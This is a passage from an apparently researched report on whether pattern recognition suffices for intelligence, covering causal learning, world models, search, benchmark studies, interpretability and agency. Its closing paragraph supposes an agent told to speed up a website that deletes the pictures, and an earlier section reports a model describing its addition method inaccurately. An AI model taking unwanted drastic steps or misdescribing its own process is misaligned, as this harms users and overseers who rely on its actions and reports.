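Pearl's remaining objection, he told Mackenzie, was that ChatGPT had no causal model into which it could fit new knowledge, so it would need prompting from scratch to solve a puzzle about inoculations with the same structure. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), most research on the question similarly treats later gains as better completion of causal-sounding text. Pearl's objection concerns what carries over from one problem to another, so experiments can test it, but no theorem about levels can settle it.

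A system can also discover causes by experimenting. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a neural network could learn to do this if it was trained only to predict an expert's next action. They simulated many small worlds, each with five quantities linked in a different way. In each world, the expert changed every quantity in turn, noted the effects, and used what it found to maximise one chosen quantity.

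In the training worlds, the fourth quantity never affected the fifth, but in the hardest test worlds, changing the fourth was the best way to raise the fifth. The network carried out its own experiments, found the link, and got close to the best possible score. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched four simpler rules, two of which used correlations.

Pearl is still right that somebody has to intervene, because the network could not find the links by watching alone. But the network, which was trained to predict, had learned to make the interventions itself. Its task was easier because the training data included an expert's experiments and their results. The researchers had also already chosen the five quantities and provided a way to change each one, whereas a doctor investigating a new disease has to work out what to measure.

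### Building a model of the world

Causal knowledge is part of model building, which aims to explain. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman contrasted model building with pattern recognition, which treats prediction as primary. They saw human thought, like science, as fundamentally model building.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* uses the example of *Frostbite*, an Atari game in which the player hops between ice floes to build an igloo before freezing. A neural network called DQN trained on about 924 hours of play, while the professional player it was compared with had practised for about two. A person who understands the game can also make a reasonable attempt at a new aim straight away, such as getting the lowest possible score, or beating a friend by only a little so as not to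 embarrass them. DQN had learned how much each action was worth for getting a high score, so it would have needed a lot of retraining for a new aim. A model of how the ice floes move is useful for any of these aims.

Lake and his colleagues still saw a role for pattern recognition. They thought it could make a model faster to use by learning from experience to make the most common inferences, much as a driver who understands gearboxes still changes gear by habit.

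Defenders of the pattern account can accept that a good problem-solver needs a model but deny that anyone has to design one. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt supported this position in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) by proving mathematically that any agent that keeps making good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model, however it was trained. A tide predictor that stayed accurate after any breakwater, dredging or flood would, unlike Kelvin's machine, have to contain information about how water moves.

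*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a way to extract such information from an agent's choices. As a simplified example, suppose a robot has to try to climb an icy ramp ten times. We let it choose between the goal of reaching the top at least five times and the goal of reaching it fewer than five times. A capable robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. We then repeat the choice, raising the number by one each time. If the robot first switches to the second goal at eight, its choices imply that it gets up the ramp about 70% of the time. The argument doesn't cover agents that care only about the immediate result of each action, because they can do perfectly well without a world model.

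These theorems support both Lake and his colleagues' view that flexible problem-solving needs a model and the defenders' view that training can supply one. But they apply to agents that already cope with many changes or achieve many goals, and they don't show whether a particular network does. Saying that an agent "contains" a world model is also a weak claim. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" is still ambiguous, and that researchers can treat even a rule for choosing actions as implicitly containing one. By this report's definition, a system must be able to use its model to work out what would happen, not just have the right habits.

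### Combining familiar parts

Anyone who understands "the dog chased the postman" also understands "the postman chased the dog". The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn based an objection to neural networks on facts like this in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They argued that people can do this because thoughts have parts, which the mind combines according to rules. The spam filter described earlier has no such rules. It only counts words, so it would give both sentences the same score.

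Fodor and Pylyshyn knew that a more complicated network could tell the two sentences apart. They argued that a network which only learns associations might master one sentence and fail on the other, so it would be a coincidence if it handled both. If its internal states had parts that it combined by rules, it would be a symbol-processing system built out of artificial neurons. They thought the rules would then explain its intelligence, and the network would only carry them out.

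Lake and Marco Baroni replied with an experiment in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They gave people a few examples of a made-up language, in which "dax" meant a red circle, "dax fep" meant three red circles, and "zup" meant a yellow circle. To work out that "zup fep" means three yellow circles, a person has to separate "fep" from "dax" and attach it to a new word. People got about 81% of such problems right, including harder ones with several words like "fep".

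Lake and Baroni trained a small neural network on a long series of tiny languages, each with different rules, so it could not succeed by memorising what the words meant. It had to learn to work out rules from a few examples, and it got about 82% of its answers right. This shows that a network can learn to combine parts about as well as people do, without anyone programming in the rules of combination.

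In other tests, however, the network failed completely when the correct output was longer than any in its training data. Fodor and Pylyshyn could argue that a system that really had the rule for "three times" could apply it to a sequence of any length. People also lose their place in long sequences, but they can usually say what they were trying to do, and they can finish with pencil and paper.

### Looking ahead

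The contribution of search, which means trying out possible steps before choosing one, is easiest to measure in games. In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain, it has a neural network that takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. On its own, the network plays by recognition in the narrow sense. To look ahead, the program follows these steps:

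1. Starting from the current position, it follows moves that have led to good results so far, with a bonus for moves that the network favours and the program has rarely tried. It stops at a position it has not yet evaluated.
2. The network estimates who will win from there.
3. The program uses this estimate to update the average result of every move along the path.
4. It repeats this many times (1,600 times per move during training) and then generally plays the move it has tried most often.

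Silver and colleagues compared versions of the program on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The network alone had a rating of 3,055, while the program with look-ahead reached 5,185 at five seconds a move. If the usual formula holds over such a large gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with look-ahead.

The network was nevertheless a strong player. AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program that used search to beat the European champion, was rated only 3,144. Much of the network's skill had also come from search. During training, the developers repeatedly adjusted the network to predict the moves that search had selected, and the improved network then made the next round of search stronger. Something similar may happen when a chess master sees at a glance a move that once took ten minutes to find.

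Anian Ruoss and colleagues took this much further in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024). They trained a network on 10 million chess games in which Stockfish, a program that searches, had evaluated the moves. The network estimated the chance of winning after each legal move, and the program played the move with the highest estimate. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only about 2,300 against other programs. People have little time to look ahead in fast games, which probably helped it. When the program was winning easily, it sometimes failed to settle on one of several good moves, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among them.

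Recognition can replace much of the search, at least where a searching program has already labelled billions of examples, but nobody can provide such labels for an unsolved problem.

Reasoning models, which are language models trained on problems with checkable answers, search for solutions in text. Suppose the task is to make 24 from the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8, using each once. A model might write that 7 × 4 is 28, so it needs to make 4 from the two eights. It tries 8 − 8, 8 ÷ 8, 8 + 8 and 8 × 8, but none gives 4. It writes that this approach has failed and starts again from 8 ÷ 8 = 1. Then 7 − 1 is 6, and 6 × 4 is 24.

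Everything a reasoning model writes becomes part of its input, so it can look back at what it has already tried. AlphaGo Zero's developers wrote its search procedure by hand, whereas in a reasoning model the same next-token predictor proposes steps, checks them and backtracks. Training makes these behaviours more common when they lead to correct answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that one of its models came to re-examine its own steps without first being trained on worked examples of doing so. This search is less orderly than AlphaGo Zero's, because the model can try the same failed approach twice.

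### Too narrow or too broad

In each of these disputes, a critic named an ability that pattern recognition supposedly lacked, and someone replied by pointing to a system that had learned some of it. The critic can fairly ask what wouldn't count as pattern recognition, and this is the main difficulty for the pattern account. If the term is used narrowly, the account is incomplete. AlphaGo Zero's network recognises patterns, for example, but more than 2,000 points of the program's rating came from how it used the network. Broadening the term to cover everything intelligent systems do reduces the account to the claim that they make use of regularities.

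Kurzweil's theory suggests a view between the two, in which intelligence consists of many narrow recognisers connected in the right way. But the same is true of almost any computation. Suppose a recogniser has two inputs, each 0 or 1, gives both a weight of −1, and fires when the score is above −1.5. It fires unless both inputs are 1, which brings the score down to −2. Engineers can build a whole digital computer out of such recognisers, which they call NAND gates. A payroll program therefore also consists of narrow recognisers connected in the right way. An intelligent system must differ in how its recognisers are connected, and the claim doesn't specify which connections it needs.

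A more promising reading is that a system trained to predict varied enough examples will acquire causal knowledge, models, rules of combination and search without anyone designing them. Pearl holds that people are born with a causal template, which they then update. If machines need such a template too, his view conflicts with this reading. The reading can also be tested. The five-quantity experiment supports it, while the small network's failure on longer outputs counts against it. Its defenders have to stretch "examples" to include a system's own successful attempts, since reasoning models also learn from those.

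This reading avoids the dilemma, but it explains only how a system might become intelligent, not what intelligence is, just as practice makes a pianist but is not the same thing as playing well. (François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, would make this distinction differently.) The person in the opening exchange who calls a program intelligent because it has found the patterns in a mass of text could adopt this reading, but would then have to show that the program can also solve unfamiliar problems.

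## What do experiments show about how current models solve problems?

Researchers have run three kinds of experiments on how models solve problems. They have changed superficial details of familiar problems to see whether models still solve them, given models problems unlike those in their training, and traced what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. The first two kinds show whether a model succeeds but not how, because it may have understood the problem or memorised the answer.

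### Changing the surface of a problem

GSM8K is a collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems that developers often use to compare language models. By 2024 the best models solved about 95% of its test questions, but the questions were on the web, so the models could have memorized some of the answers. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new questions that needed the same steps as the originals, and tested 25 models on them.

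They also made harder versions of the questions. One question asked for the cost of a long phone call with a lower rate after ten minutes. The harder version added another rate after 25 minutes and a discount on bills above $10. In a last version, they added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't change the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from two small models, Phi-3-mini and Gemma 2 9B, and two of OpenAI's strongest models at the time. Of these four, only o1-preview was a reasoning model.

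| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers lowered scores only slightly, and it's unclear how much of the drop was real. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was at the high end of the scores on the variants, as we would expect if the originals had leaked into the training data. But all the models answered the same 100 originals, so if those happened to be slightly easier than the variants, nearly every model would do better on them. Chance can also move a score on 100 questions by several points. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the drop is no longer significant under a different statistical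 test proposed by critics.

The drop in accuracy from the irrelevant clause is much too large to be chance. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In school problems, a number that follows "but" usually has to be used for something, so a system that relied on that regularity would make this mistake. Mirzadeh and colleagues then gave models eight worked solutions to versions of the same question that had different numbers and no irrelevant clause. Some models did much better, but others barely improved.

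Some of these questions could mislead a careful person too. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyer plans to donate some of each. The donation doesn't affect the intended answer, but a pupil might reasonably assume that the teacher mentioned it for a reason. Other mistakes are harder to excuse. In another question, a shopper buys supplies at today's prices, and an added detail is that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90. We would need people's scores on the same questions to know how far the models fall short of people.

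Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models don't reason logically, but try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. This explanation fits the small models better than o1-preview, which did no worse when the problems were two clauses longer. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered o1-preview's score by 15 points, compared with 63 for Phi-3-mini. All four models are now old, and the experiment would have to be repeated to establish whether current models still use irrelevant details in their calculations.

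A second well-known experiment used puzzles that the researchers could make harder one step at a time. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same or similar models. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On harder puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both kinds scored zero.

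Critics replied that the hardest puzzles tested something other than reasoning. A tower of N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. Even at five tokens a move, the full list would take more than 160,000 tokens, more than these models could write in one answer. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports asking several models instead for a short program that would print the moves. They nearly always got it right in fewer than 5,000 tokens, although the comment notes that there were too few trials for firm statistics. It also notes that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the original experiment had no solution. Under the puzzle's rules, six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three people, so failing to get them across was not a mistake by the model.

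Occasional mistakes could also make accuracy collapse on longer puzzles. A solver that knows the right method but gets one move in a thousand wrong, and never notices, would complete a seven-disk tower (127 moves) 88% of the time, a ten-disk tower (1,023 moves) 36% of the time, and a 15-disk tower almost never. So a score of zero doesn't show whether a solver lacks a method or has a good one but makes occasional mistakes. However, a person with a good method would probably check the position now and then.

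The program is weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses and a model could have remembered the solution. But the number of moves is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule determines each next move. Puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks may allow many possible moves at each step, and the shortest solution can be very hard to find even when it is short. This may be why models could carry out more than a hundred Hanoi moves correctly and still fail at planning puzzles that require far fewer.

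### Solving unfamiliar problems

The computer scientist François Chollet designed a test in which memory would help as little as possible. The test is based on his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Measuring this requires knowing how much the system knew at the start, how much it practised, and how different the new tasks are from the ones it practised. If two people become equally decent at chess, one after 20 games and the other after 2,000, the first is more intelligent by this measure. The Atari network that learned *Frostbite* would rate poorly, whatever its final score, because it needed so much practice.

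In the first ARC test, each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. For example, the second grid in every pair might contain only the largest shape from the first, moved to the bottom edge. The solver has to work out the rule, which is different for each task, and apply it to a new grid. This takes only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count. As models improved, ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, made a harder set called ARC-AGI-2.

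ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, replaced the grids with simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what the aim is, then plan how to achieve it. One game is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. People can solve all of the games, but the best model scored about 0.5% when ARC Prize released them.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the test set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

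| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other set-up, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and another feature condenses the history when it gets too long.

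The same features had already helped an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with the features on, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected to a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because only Sol's score came from the standard set-up. (A harness is the software that connects a model to a test.) The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. TNW also pointed out that Astra scored higher with the memory features and no reasoning effort than with maximum effort and without those features.

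The headline goes too far, though, because the features let the model keep work it has already done but give it no information about the games. We wouldn't credit a person's success to their memory rather than to them. The standard set-up is better for comparing models from different companies, since it treats them all alike. The higher score is at least as relevant to whether a machine can solve unfamiliar problems, because anyone using such a machine would leave its memory on.

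Astra also learned with little trial and error. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and taken the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the memory features on and effort at maximum, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels. Once a leading model had figured out how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more trial and error than people, even when they eventually succeeded.

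As it played, Astra took notes on the positions of objects, the rules it had found and its unfinished plans, in a shorthand it made up as it went along. In a separate test that let it write and run code, it built a program to find its way through the maze game, then added one for combat and another for the patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. These programs come close to the earlier definition of a world model, since Astra could use them to work out what a move would do before making it. Part of the world model was therefore in files outside the network.

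The result is harder to interpret under Chollet's definition, however. The action count covers only the experience Astra gained inside each game, not its training, which may have given it more practice with games and puzzles than any person gets in a lifetime. Outsiders can't measure that practice without access to the training data. People also bring years of experience to the test, and whatever evolution has given them. ARC Prize tried to make the comparison fair by using games that require only basic knowledge, but it can't rule out that training on many similar games made these more familiar to Astra.

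ARC Prize's criterion for artificial general intelligence is that a system can acquire any skill as efficiently as a person, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra can. Unlike the work of running a restaurant, the games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the same action in the same position always has the same effect.

### Evidence from research mathematics

Unsolved problems in mathematics are another good test, since nobody has an answer for the model to copy. The research-level problems in FrontierMath Tier 4 have been solved, but the test's makers keep most of the answers unpublished. OpenAI gives its model Astra's score as 98% in the model's announcement, and Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the test, gives it as 97.6%. The test marks the final answer, so a model could sometimes be right through a lucky guess or an unproved shortcut, but it could hardly do so on almost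 every problem.

OpenAI makes stronger claims. It says that Astra has helped with long-standing unsolved problems, and it wrote in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is about networks of points and links that stay in one piece if any single link is cut. It states that we can always choose closed loops in such a network so that every link lies on exactly two of them. In a network made from the edges of a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces work, because every edge borders two faces. The cube is an easy case, but a proof has to cover every such network.

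These are the developer's own claims, and they should count as unverified unless independent mathematicians confirm the proofs. A correct proof would be strong evidence that a model can solve unfamiliar problems, and people can check it without knowing how the model found it. But the proof would reveal little about the model's method, because the model might have found it through one good idea or after many unpublished failed attempts.

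### Tracing a two-step inference

To learn how a model reaches an answer, researchers have to look inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. In one example, they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". It might have inferred that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have learned that "Austin" often follows a sentence with "Dallas" and "capital" in it.

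Individual neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because most of them respond to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a more readable network to imitate part of the model. It has 30 million features, which are units that each respond to relatively few inputs and often correspond to a recognisable idea. They then traced which features had influenced which others on the way to the answer:

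1. The word "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, which activate features for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activates features that make the model more likely to name a capital city.
3. The Texas features and the name-a-capital features together raise the probability of "Austin".

They also found a shortcut that led from Dallas to Austin without going through Texas, so the model was using both methods at once.

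Because the readable network is only an imitation, the researchers tested these steps on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave an answer that wasn't a capital. They also replaced the Texas features with California features, found by asking the same question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only associated Dallas with Austin, replacing the Texas features should not have produced California's capital.

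This is good evidence, but only for one question in one model. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and that they chose their examples from those. Even in those cases, they thought they had found only a small part of what the model was doing.

In July 2026, a larger study by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a way to find words that a model is ready to use but hasn't written. For each word in the vocabulary, they calculated how a change in the model's internal state affects its chance of producing that word now or later, averaged over a thousand passages. They could then see which words were most active at each stage of the model's calculation, and swap one for another.

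In one test, the model had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" was active inside the model, although it appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried similar swaps on 50 two-step questions, and the answer changed to fit the new middle step in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

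Gurnee and colleagues tested whether swapping the animal changed the answer only because the model's representation of "spider" already included the number 8. They compared swapping the animal with swapping the number directly. Swapping the animal took effect at an earlier stage of the calculation, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number. The failed swaps are harder to explain. One possible reason is that the method only finds ideas that a single token can express.

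The same method revealed a form of planning. Given a line of verse ending in "night", the model had "fight" ready as a rhyme before it began the second line, which it ended with "coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead, so the change affected the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme. Although the model outputs one token at a time, its choice of a token can therefore depend on a word that comes later.

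Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active of these words at every position, across a range of layers, except any that the model was about to write. In the strongest version of this experiment, the model got almost none of the two-step questions right. But it still wrote fluently, judged whether a review was positive, and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

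A model can use a piece of information for one task and not for another. Researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in good Spanish.

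These experiments suggest that the same model can rely on pattern recognition alone, in the narrow sense, for some tasks but not others. Continuing a Spanish sentence may need only well-practised associations between words. Naming an author seems to involve identifying the language and then using it to look up the answer, and the model can use the same internal word "Spanish" to answer many other questions. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's research on its own models, so independent replication is valuable. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes reproducing a small example on an open model, but not the large experiments.

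### An unusual way to add

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it gives the answer immediately. One group of features roughly estimates the sum. In parallel, another group works only on the last digits, and has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, for example, only 95 ends in 5, so the two results together give the exact answer. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, in which you add the last digits and carry the one. It had presumably learned that explanation from text, separately from learning to add.

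Other models seem to use geometry to add. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a shape like a coiled spring, or helix, and proposed that the models add by rotating around it. For example, on a clock face marked 0 to 9, a number ending in 6 is six tenths of a turn and one ending in 9 is nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which ends at 5. The rotation gives the last digit, and the position along the length of the helix represents the size of the number.

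Neither method looks like what children learn, but the models can still be said to add, as can children who count on their fingers. The working definition of intelligence doesn't require a solver to use our methods or to describe its own accurately. A strange method is a problem when it works only for familiar cases. The memorised digit pairs work reasonably well beyond familiar cases, because the hundred pairs cover the last digits of any two whole numbers.

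### Good predictions without the law of gravitation

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict planets' orbits also discovers the physics behind them. The network used a strange method that failed this test. Johannes Kepler accurately described the shape of the planets' orbits in the 17th century, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law that also applies to other objects. Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

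Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network of the same general type as a language model to predict each planet's next position. It did this almost perfectly, even for solar systems that were not in its training data. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, giving it the correct force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system. If the network had learned Newton's law while learning to predict orbits, it should have needed only a few examples to get the other forces right, but it predicted them poorly.

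They repeated the exercise with thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the network's outputs. Five different samples produced five different formulas, all nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. When they ran the same search on the outputs of a simpler program that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

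The network failed the test on our solar system even though it didn't need to know the planets' masses. The researchers had rescaled the forces on each planet so that the largest was always 1, which removes the planet's mass from the problem. Without this step, the test would have been unfair, because a network that receives only positions can't tell how massive a planet is. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star, just as heavy and light stones fall at the same rate. The researchers also trained another network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses and gave it the correct force at two points on each path. That network failed too, and the best-fitting formula made the force fall off as 1/eʳ instead of 1/r².

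Like Kelvin's tide predictor, the network seems to have predicted well without representing the forces involved, because its task didn't require it to. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When they trained one to reconstruct the board from the list of moves, it often got some pieces wrong, but the incorrect board allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. The network seemed to have kept the distinctions it needed to predict legal moves and lost many others.

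This result counts against the hope that accurate prediction will always lead a system to the underlying laws. It is consistent with Richens and Everitt's theorem, which covers only agents that cope with many kinds of change. The orbit network had processed millions of solar systems, but they all obeyed the same rules and its task was always the same. A language model's training text is far more varied and includes Newton's law in words and symbols, so the experiment doesn't settle what a large language model would learn. The researchers also tested for only one set of laws, and a network could have some other useful model that they didn't look for.

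If Vafa and colleagues had tested only their network's predictions of orbits, they would have had no reason to doubt that it understood planetary motion. A language model that passes every current test could have similar gaps in understanding that those tests miss. But the orbit network's predictions are still accurate even though it hasn't learned gravity, and someone who only needs to know where to point a telescope could rely on them.

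## Can a system be intelligent without having goals of its own?

The network that learned to predict orbits can calculate where Jupiter will be next, and nobody thinks it wants Jupiter to go there. But it solves only one kind of problem, so it is a poor example of intelligence without goals. A model that can prove theorems and work out unfamiliar games would be a better example, provided it has no goals. Whether it has any depends on what having a goal involves, and philosophers and engineers define that very differently.

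### Three accounts of agency

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives the strictest account, which starts from living cells and sets three conditions for being an agent. First, a system must mark itself off from its surroundings (individuality), as a bacterium does by continually rebuilding its own membrane. A clock counts as a single thing only because people find it useful to treat it as one. Second, the system itself must regulate its dealings with its environment, at least some of the time (interactional asymmetry). Someone who dives off a cliff falls just like someone who slips, but only the diver brought the fall about. Third, what the system does must be able to succeed or fail by standards that arise from the system itself (normativity). A planet can't fail to follow its orbit, but a bacterium that swims away from sugar is failing at something it needs to do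 to survive.

An agent has to meet all three conditions. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from that person's own body, but they serve no goal. A kitten gets the warmth it needs when its mother pulls it closer, but the mother is the one acting. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Barandiaran and colleagues think that being alive is enough for agency but not necessary, because other things, such as a set of habits, might also sustain themselves through what they do. On their view, lighting a cigarette can count as an action even though it harms the smoker's body, because it sustains the habit. The biologist Johannes Jaeger claims instead that only organisms are agents.

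The American philosopher Daniel Dennett required much less. *The Intentional Stance* (1987) describes how we can predict a thing's behaviour by working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then assuming it will act rationally. For example, someone playing against a chess program can predict that it will take an undefended queen, because it "wants" to win and "knows" the queen is undefended, even though they can't predict its moves from its circuits. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and desires, and there is no further question of whether it really has them.

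Engineers have their own account, which comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward. They call whatever selects the actions an agent, and its goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) defended this usage by comparing reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers. Both kinds of system learn to respond to particular inputs with particular outputs. But only reinforcement learning produces systems that make use of how their outputs affect what they encounter next, so Butlin counts only those systems as agents.

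The table applies the three accounts to four kinds of machine.

| | Self-maintaining system (Barandiaran and colleagues) | Intentional stance (Dennett) | Learning from reward (Butlin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Barely | No |
| Chess engine | No | Yes | Only if it learned from the results of its own games |
| Language model | No | Sometimes | Not after the first stage of training, but arguably after reinforcement learning |
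| Language-model agent | No, though it comes closer | Yes, during a task | Yes, if its developers trained it with reinforcement learning |

A thermostat switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. People choose the temperatures, and nothing happens to the thermostat if the room freezes, so it has no standards of its own. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) describes agents as systems in which goals take the place of equilibria. A cup of tea reaches room temperature without aiming at it, and the thermostat differs from the tea mainly because its designer had a goal. Dennett allowed that we can say the thermostat wants the room to be warm, but a description of its switch predicts its behaviour just as well. He also noted that the same device could control something else, such as the speed of a car. As we add more ways for it to sense and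 affect the room, fewer interpretations fit, and Dennett saw no sharp point at which it would start to have real beliefs.

Butlin's criterion depends on how a system learned, which gives odd results for games. AlphaGo Zero is an agent because it learned from wins and losses in its own games. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to copy Stockfish's evaluations is not an agent, although it plays chess at grandmaster level and an opponent might never notice that it learned differently. The network in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment with five quantities is a harder case. It learned only to copy an expert's next action, but in new worlds it ran experiments whose only use was to inform its later actions. Butlin could reply that the goal was the expert's, but the expert wasn't there in the new worlds.

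*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the three conditions to language models. A model fails the individuality condition because people maintain it and its own activity does nothing to keep it in existence. It fails the normativity condition because its developers choose the measure of error it learns from. They think it partly meets the asymmetry condition. A prompt starts it, but its own words then become part of its input, and tools give it more influence over what it receives next.

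Barandiaran and colleagues' claim that language models never detect their own mistakes unprompted is out of date, since reasoning models now often correct themselves. But their main reason still holds, because a model doesn't depend on its own success as a bacterium does. A critic could object that people also got their standards from outside, through evolution and upbringing. Barandiaran and colleagues answer that people take in social norms and then succeed or fail by them, which partly shapes who they are. Training also changes a model according to its successes and failures, so the dispute is over whether that is enough or the system must also keep itself going. A model that had to earn the money for its own electricity would be a harder case.

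On Dennett's account, the answer depends on the model and the text. After only its first stage of training, a model will continue a pirate's speech as a pirate and a bishop's sermon as a bishop, so attributing goals to the character is more useful than attributing them to the model. Later training makes one character, the helpful assistant, much more stable, and we can then predict a good deal of what it writes by assuming that it is trying to answer the question.

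On the strictest account of agency, every capable AI system shows that intelligence can exist without it. A chess engine, for example, can beat us without having needs of its own. But this account leaves out much of what people mean when they ask whether a machine has goals. This report's working definition of agency, acting on an environment in pursuit of goals, is closer to Dennett's and the engineers' accounts, and it makes the question harder to answer.

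### Acting unsupervised and choosing goals

A dishwasher runs for two hours without help, but it has no goals of its own. Barandiaran and Almendros call such machines automatic, and reserve the word "autonomous" for systems that set their own standards.

Language-model agents are somewhere in between, because they are given a final goal but set intermediate goals themselves. Suppose someone tells an agent to make a website load faster. It might decide to time each page, compress the pictures and remove an old script, without being asked to do any of these things. It might also delete the pictures altogether, since that would make the site faster too. A system can therefore choose goals that its user would hate without choosing its final goal.

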